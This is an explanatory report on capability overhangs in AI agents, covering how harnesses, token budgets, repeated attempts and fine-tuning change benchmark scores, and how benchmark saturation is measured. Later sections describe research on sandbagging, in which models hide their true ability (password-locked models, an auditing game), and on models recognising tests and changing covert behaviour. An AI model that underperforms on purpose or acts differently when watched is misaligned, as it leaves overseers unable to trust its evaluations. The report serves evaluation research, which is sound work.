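# Capability overhang in AI agents, and what saturated benchmarks reveal about it

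## What is a capability overhang?

A capability overhang is a gap between what an AI model could do and what it has so far done in tests or practical use. The term applies mostly to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It is especially relevant to agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task over many steps. The gap matters because people rely on test scores to make decisions about a model, including whether to release it, and a model can score far below what it would achieve under better conditions.

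A case from July 2026 is a clear example of a capability overhang. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had by then solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor score to the official software that connected models to the games. That software did not retain a model's reasoning during play, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record of play grew too long. Without retraining the model, OpenAI ran it with software that kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, and the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A guide on the site Agentpedia puts the scores on the benchmark's public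 games at 13.3% before the change and 38.3% after, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

### What goes into an agent's score

An agent is a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat the loop as the defining feature, so a model that answers a prompt once doesn't qualify. The model itself only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into commands and file edits, returns the results to the model and controls what stays in its memory. Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the part that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory modules the "scaffold", but other writers use the words interchangeably. This report uses "harness" for both parts,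 since both lie outside the model and affect its score.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The inference budget is the amount an agent may use on a task, measured in attempts, time, money or, most often, tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance after its main training. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term for everything from carefully written prompts to external tools. Light fine-tuning, which is a little extra training on the kind of task at hand, also counts.

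A score therefore measures a model, a harness and a budget together, which people easily forget. When OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra took on ARC-AGI-3, the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The 7.8% is Sol's leaderboard score, so it differs from the 13.3% on the public games.) TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage, pointed out that Astra's score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, while Sol's came from the standard one. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Astra scored 62.7% in it. That is still far above Sol's score, but the adapted harness closed nearly all of Astra's remaining distance to a perfect score.

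### Where the word comes from

In AI, "overhang" first referred to hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012 about computing power that could accumulate before the right software existed, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for one is written. Many such systems would then be running almost immediately after the first. Without an overhang, the first system would be very expensive to run, and such systems would stay rare for a while.

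Bostrom also suggested that a smart AI might quickly become much better by reading what human civilisation has already written, according to the notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*. One participant objected that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, the builders would have used it already, while their system was weak. The same objection applies to every later kind of overhang, so anyone who claims that useful ability is available but unused needs to explain why nobody has used it.

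One explanation for an overhang is that nobody has noticed it. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones described an overhang in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* as having long had the means to build transformative AI without anyone realising it. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects a hundred times larger within months. The unused resource was now the capacity to build a much stronger system, which is more than hardware alone but not yet the hidden abilities of an existing system.

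Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was using the term in that last sense by November 2022. In his newsletter, *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which language models perform badly at small sizes and then suddenly much better past some size. He noticed that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each. He concluded that "today’s models are far more capable than we think", and wondered what other abilities nobody had thought to test for. In March 2023 he extended the point to GPT-4, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities at release, so they didn't know the full range of possible misuse either. He has continued to use the phrase, including in the headline "Cyber capability overhang"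 in *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025).

OpenAI used the term differently in January 2026. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. These definitions differ slightly, since a firm could use a model heavily and gain little. But in both, the abilities are publicly known and the shortfall is in how much people use or benefit from them, whereas Clark had been worried about abilities that the makers themselves hadn't found.

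The two ideas overlap in practice. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) defines the term much as OpenAI does, as the distance between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them, but Mollick's best example is closer to Clark's. He asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book, and it opened Blender, complicated 3D modelling software, and built an animated scene. Mollick, who writes about AI for a living, had not known it could operate Blender.

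### Three gaps that share the name

A little notation keeps these apart. Let S(m, h, b) be the success rate of model m on some benchmark, with harness h and inference budget b. Suppose a tester measures the model with harness h₀ and budget b₀, while a typical user works with h₁ and b₁. Let C be the most that anyone is prepared to spend. Then:

elicitation gap = [the highest S(m, h, b) that costs no more than C] − S(m, h₀, b₀)

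adoption gap = S(m, h₀, b₀) − S(m, h₁, b₁)

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but 38.3% when run with OpenAI's harness instead, so the elicitation gap was at least 25 percentage points. The gap may have been larger, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's harness was the best one available.

The two gaps add up to the best reachable performance minus typical performance, because the measured score cancels out. Better testing can therefore shrink the elicitation gap and widen the adoption gap by the same amount, with no change in the model or in how people use it. A claim that "the overhang is growing" is hard to assess without knowing which gap the speaker means. The adoption gap can even be negative. Agentpedia's guide describes OpenAI's harness as an approximation of how the company runs its models in its products, and a customer with a good product may well do better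 than a tester with a bare harness.

The adoption gap is also hard to measure, because typical users don't take benchmarks. OpenAI instead counts the reasoning tokens that people's requests use, and heavy users use seven times as many as typical users. The company calls this measure an imperfect proxy. It compares users with each other and doesn't directly measure the most the model could do for either group.

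The cost limit C has to be in the definition or the elicitation gap loses its meaning. With no limit, an agent could attempt a task millions of times, and wherever a checker can recognise a right answer, sheer repetition would sooner or later produce many of them. Almost every model's best score would drift upwards, and the gap would mostly describe the tester's bank balance. (The harness needs a limit of its own: one with the answers written into it would give any model full marks.)

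A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared how long tasks take human experts with how many tokens agents need for them, using its own hacking tasks and software tasks from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes an expert one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. For one series of hacking tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In other tests, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Either practice is defensible as long as the reader knows the budget.

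The remaining gap is between the models a company keeps to itself and those it sells. Because these are different models, better testing or heavier use of the public one will not close it. However, an ability can pass from one kind of gap to another, since a skill that testers have to work to draw out of one model may appear unprompted in its successor. Clark described something like this after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, in April 2026. Earlier models had shown such skill only with effort, and he told an audience that this led the company to expect its next large model to have the skill built in, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

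People use all of these senses in arguments about how fast to develop AI. The website If Anyone Builds It rejects an old argument for building AI quickly so that spare hardware never accumulates (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*). The technology analyst Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suspects that a slowdown would suit the leading companies because it would give them time to work off the overhangs they have created.

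### Why agents leave more room for hidden ability

The wording of a prompt alone once hid much of what a model could do, even when the model only answered questions and testers had few settings to get wrong. Asking a model to "think step by step" before it answers often improves the answer, sometimes by a lot. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper demonstrating this came out 19 months after the one introducing GPT-3. During that time, people had access to a model that was much more capable than they thought.

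Whoever sets up an agent has to choose not only its prompt but also its tools, what it remembers, its budget, when it should stop, and whether it works alone or with copies of itself in separate roles. Poor choices do more damage on longer tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and any failed step ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a badly designed tool or unreliable memory could still make a competent model look incapable.

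Very small changes to an agent can affect its performance. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, altered one instruction in an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The new wording encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then reminded it of its goal and set it going again. The agent got no new facts or tools, but its average score on ARC-AGI-3 rose in all four configurations, by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points. The runs also cost more, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better use of information from that of extra computation, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain. Extra help can also lower scores, as it did when an agent using GPT-5.5 practised on tutorial mazes before attempting the target maze.

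Testers may need to look for a good harness for each model, because *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that one harness suits them all. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software bug are counted as failures. Some of that difference may come from the tools, because the simplest harness had a different set from the other two. But a harness that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simple loop on those questions for Anthropic's models and not for Google's or OpenAI's. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder questions the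 most capable of the Anthropic models gained the most.

Searching for the best setting is also expensive. Starace's design called for 6,255 runs (three harnesses, five models, 139 questions, three attempts at each), all with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Testing four budgets and three kinds of memory as well would require twelve times as many runs. This expense partly answers the old objection that nobody would leave useful ability unused, since testers must pay for the search without knowing whether there is anything to find.

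### Success and failure as evidence

If an agent solves a task without a leaked answer or a lucky guess, the model can do that task with at least one harness and budget. Later failures don't change that, although a single success doesn't show that the model would succeed reliably. A failure shows only that the agent failed with the harness and budget tested. To show that the model lacks the ability, testers would have to see it fail with every combination of harness and budget within the cost limit, and nobody tests them all.

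"The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated hacking exercises, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could solve it with more. AISI concludes that a failure may mean the run's token budget was too small.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because further training, a new harness or a way of interacting that nobody has yet invented might always turn a failure into a success. Its main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type, which it treats as a clear case of poor elicitation.

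That is logically correct, but a failure is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the tester was to bring out the ability if the model had it. Suppose the odds are even that a model can do a certain task. If the tester's methods would reveal a real ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If they would reveal it only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 47%, and the tester has learned almost nothing. Testers rarely know how likely their methods are to reveal an ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model.

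## How much more can the same model do when it is run differently?

To judge how much a failed test shows about what a model can do, a tester needs to estimate how much the untried settings could have added. Researchers have measured this for most of the things a tester can change: the prompt, the tools and harness, the budget, the number of attempts, the number of agents and a little extra training. The gains range from nothing to several times the original score and depend heavily on the task.

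### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied "post-training enhancements", which are techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts or fine-tuning. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test aren't the same amount of progress, so they converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

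The conversion starts with a model trained with compute C. Measure its score, then add the enhancement and measure the new, higher score. Next, estimate C′, the compute it would have taken to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% with a calculator. If reaching 50% without the calculator would have taken five times the training compute, the calculator's gain on that test is 5.

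Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results, which often allowed only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, maths and dates it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as much compute, so the tools were worth a factor of at least 20 there. Some of their other estimates:

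| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| An agent with memory and copies of itself (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times higher |
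| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. A small company or a hobbyist could therefore add abilities to a model that only a very rich company could have trained.

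These gains depend heavily on the test. InstructGPT's fine-tuning was worth a factor of thousands on one kind of test and nothing on many others. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much several enhancements would add in combination. Nor did they know how the gains would change as models grew. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate what such techniques contribute over time, but according to its summary this involved "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work".

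Using more compute to run a model can make up for using less to train it, but only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. Scores levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period MIRI examined, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget.

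### Prompts, tools and harnesses

A model can't learn much from a prompt unless the prompt contains the answer, but a prompt can show it what sort of answer the tester wants, or get it to write down intermediate results that it can build on. Many current models write out their reasoning without being asked, and the effect in agents is less predictable than you would expect from the older figures. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switched the reasoning off in one model and ran it on 45 hard programming tasks. Its success rate fell by 11 points in one harness and rose slightly in two others.

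Tools let a model hand over work it does badly, such as long arithmetic, and look up facts it never learned. Better memory handling can also help. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis (2026) in which it nearly doubled the score of a small model that could hold only 20,000 tokens at once.

Some published gaps between harnesses are very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a harness designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also reports substantial differences among seven harnesses for each of three models.

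METR found no clear gain from running models in commercial harnesses. It usually tests models in two harnesses of its own, and sceptics had suggested that models would do much better in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which have far more engineering behind them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the harnesses on the length of task that a model can complete. To see how much of any difference was luck, METR repeatedly resampled its results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simpler harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

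One possible reason is that the commercial products are designed to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR also admits that its versions of the two products were unpolished, so the products might be able to do better than these results suggest.

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, an open-source rival called OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Repeating a run with the same setup also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most earlier comparisons had run each combination of model and harness only once, so nobody could tell how much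 of a gap came from chance.

There were exceptions in both directions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when an answer hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The harnesses differed more reliably in cost. One model cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

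One comparison finds a gap of 34 points and another almost none, probably because a harness can ruin a good model's performance much more easily than improve it. In one study that Liu and Han discuss, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Similarly, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness threw away the model's reasoning. Once nothing is badly broken, good harnesses seem to be nearly interchangeable, at least for programming. If that's right, a tester would do better to check the failed runs for faults than to try ten more harnesses.

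The smaller gaps in the literature may be partly due to chance. In Wang, Lv and colleagues' *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% of research tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues suggest that elaborate harnesses distract good models, but the gap amounts to only five of 82 tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points, but there were only 15 tasks, and chance alone moved the score by 13 points.

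The harness may also affect how often a model succeeds more than whether it can succeed at all. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on long AI-research tasks, three times each, in different harnesses. A model's best score of the three barely depended on the harness, differing by at most 0.035, while its average score differed by up to 0.055. The choice among good harnesses therefore matters a bit less to a tester who only wants to know whether a dangerous skill exists than to a customer who needs the model to work every time.

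### The budget

With more tokens, an agent can try an approach, find that it fails and start on another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what this is worth on seven benchmarks. The team, most of it from AISI, used one simple harness, replaced old material with summaries when an agent's memory filled up, and let agents submit answers repeatedly. They then plotted success against tokens used. On five of the benchmarks they could compare the budget that published tests typically use with a much larger one:

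| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
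| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it comes from 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The two software benchmarks look as if they gain little from extra tokens, mainly because their typical budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens barely improved performance. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model giving medical advice cannot check its answer that way.

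The token budget matters most on hacking tasks. AISI estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The upward trend in task length over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so testing at a fixed budget understates their abilities more than those of older models.

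AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. That seems to contradict MIRI, but whether improvement stops may depend on the model. On the same corporate-network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled at a low level, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top. Extra tokens didn't help on every test of software skill either. When METR quadrupled the budget of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, its result barely changed.

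A single run with a large token budget is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before, and a tester has to pay for many tasks and several repeats. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This falls as the budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens are spent on hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know whether an attack would be profitable. It's less suitable for finding out the most a model can do, because the hardest tasks may be solved only with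 much larger budgets.

### Trying again

Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so running the same agent ten times raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to about 89%.

Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer. Without a checker, the agent has to pick one of its ten answers at random, and it is still right only 20% of the time. A mediocre checker limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong answers. If the agent submits the first answer the checker accepts, ten attempts give it a right answer 69% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above 71%.

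Taking the most common answer from several runs is a simple substitute for a checker. It works well when mistakes vary from run to run and right answers agree, as they tend to in maths. If the agent makes the same mistake 30% of the time and gets the right answer 20% of the time, voting lowers accuracy because it favours the mistake.

The arithmetic also goes wrong when applied to a benchmark's average score. An agent that scores 20% might have a one-in-five chance on every task, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to 89%. Or it might always solve a fifth of the tasks and never the rest, in which case ten attempts would leave it at 20%.

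Real agents fall in between. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with the short attempts. However, the ten-attempt score counts a question as solved if any of the ten answers is right, so it assumes a perfect checker, which someone who needed the answer to a Humanity's Last Exam question would not have.

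They also tested the effect of a checker by telling some agents whether each answer was correct and telling others only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points for the agents that got feedback and 9 for those that didn't. The 9-point figure overstates the gain because the scoring counted an agent's best answer rather than its last. On HealthBench, agents often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

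It is fair to give an agent this kind of feedback when people doing the same task would get it too. A programmer can run the tests, and a hacker knows whether he has got in, so a score from a single attempt understates what a persistent user could achieve. There is usually no such quick check on a legal opinion or a diagnosis, and a score from many attempts greatly overstates what a user could achieve.

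### Several agents at once

A group of agents can divide up a task, or some can propose actions while others criticise them. The LATS figure in Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggests a large benefit, but at 80 times the running cost, and it's unclear what a single agent would have done with 80 times the tokens. In METR's more elaborate harness, Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop. Starace found roughly the reverse on general-assistant tasks, where a similar division of labour helped Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's. The models and tasks were different, so both results may be right, but testers can't assume that more agents will help.

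### A little extra training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, though only slightly. It can teach a model the format of a task, how to use a tool, or simply to try. It can also make an ability depend on one setting. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models fine-tuned on records of one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

One objection to using fine-tuning as a test is that the extra training may have taught the model a new ability rather than brought out one it already had. This distinction is important for deciding whether an earlier test missed something, though it hardly matters to someone worried about misuse by people who can train the model themselves.

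### Searching for a skill that researchers have hidden

A tester could try all of this and still not know whether the model could do more. Some researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a skill in a model, so that they know what a perfect search would find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The resulting models could program well only with the password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without it.

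The researchers hid skills in programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, finding faults in code, and a toy task. Fine-tuning on good worked answers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance, except in fault-finding, where a large gap remained. For tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of it. One example is too little to teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject was locked with its own password.

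The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model wrote them, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own real ability, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had used the output of an earlier Claude to draw out Claude 3's skills in hacking and in areas such as biological weapons. Based on their results, this method could leave some of Claude 3's ability hidden.

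For a skill that no human has, there would be no good examples to train on. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the right ones. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never succeeded, so there was little to reward and training recovered much less of the skill. When the locked model produced random text, training recovered nothing. Reinforcement learning is therefore least dependable for the abilities that testers would most like to rule out.

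These conditions were also favorable, because nobody was trying to make the skill hard to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect "sandbagging", the concealment of true ability. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

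The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct worked example of a task restored its full performance, and the team caught it. Oak underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking challenges that required tools, and the team ran out of time to train on those. The team's final score was two out of five. A later check showed that a single example would have exposed Oak as well.

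That check also partly answers the question about revealing and teaching. Fine-tuning on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, whereas supplying the password raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning must have done more than undo the hiding. Some of the honest models also improved, one of them by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A jump in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was holding back. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do with minimal help, because the higher score is the one that counts.

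Other methods did badly. Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had recovered locked skills by training models not to refuse requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this, refusals nearly vanished but most test scores fell. They suggest that the method had worked earlier because the training data was much closer to the tests. Training Oak on tasks where it wasn't underperforming didn't help either. The tester apparently has to train the model on the right kind of task, and so must already suspect where the hidden skill lies.

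A weakness of both experiments is that the password is a simple rule researchers added to a finished model, so it may be easier to undo than whatever hides a skill in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that learned the password rule from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small.

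### Do models hold back on their own?

Outside such experiments, the evidence for deliberate underperformance is limited. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier findings that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous skills while maintaining their general performance, and that in 2024 some showed strategic underperformance spontaneously. In its own experiment, a small model told to do badly on a multiple-choice test mostly picked answers by their position in the list, which would be easy to detect. A more capable model could presumably produce a convincing spread of wrong answers, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that current models could sandbag without basic monitoring detecting it.

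To underperform deliberately on a test, a model would first have to recognise it, and current models are quite good at that. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. When one transcript of each kind was compared at random, the models picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's range did best. The true figures could be higher, because the result depends on elicitation, and the questions that brought out the ability best in one model sometimes did little better than chance with another.

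It's much less clear what models do with this knowledge. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being in a test changes how often it takes covert actions. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading their reasoning isn't a reliable way to check whether they have. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were being tested. Most of this research is about how safely models behave rather than how much they can do, so it gives little indication of how far off a capability score might be. The doubt has already affected safety testing, where at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of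 a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

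## When is a benchmark saturated, and when does that point to hidden ability?

A model may also have unmeasured ability when its harness works well and it isn't holding anything back, because the test has no tasks hard enough to show the limits of its ability. People call such a benchmark "saturated", and many infer an overhang from it, reasoning that the best models must be able to do more than the test shows. That inference is sometimes right, depending on what "saturated" means and how the models got their scores.

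### What counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near the ceiling (the highest score the benchmark can meaningfully give) and so close together that chance could explain the differences. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated instead. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

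Stagnation may end when someone finds a better way to build or run models. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. Scores can also stagnate because of a fault in the benchmark or its software. A harness that drops every model's reasoning, as the official one for ARC-AGI-3 did, could hold down all the scores together, creating an elicitation gap unrelated to saturation.

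To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance might produce. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, written as fractions, and let n be the number of items on the test. Then:

effective sample = √n

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / effective sample ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the difference you would expect by chance between two equally good models. If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 "high", one of at least 0.9 "very high" and one below 0.01 "very low".

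Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 94% and the fifth scores 90%. The result depends on whether you use the square root of 500, which is the default, or the full 500:

| Effective sample | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √500 ≈ 22 | 8.1 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | high |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 2.34 | 0.004 | very low |

The same scores on the same test can therefore mean that the benchmark is nearly useless for comparing the top models or that it separates them well, depending on whether the calculation uses the number of items or its square root. Ordinary statistics would use all 500 items, and the gap would then exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a real difference. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root, about 22, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and on the largest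 ones the full count would make even a trivial gap look decisive. That worry is fair, but they offer the square root as a compromise and don't derive it.

They also checked how much the choice matters. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category when the full test size replaced its square root. Most moved to a neighbouring category. Even comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth left fewer than half in the same category. So the index ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how many are saturated.

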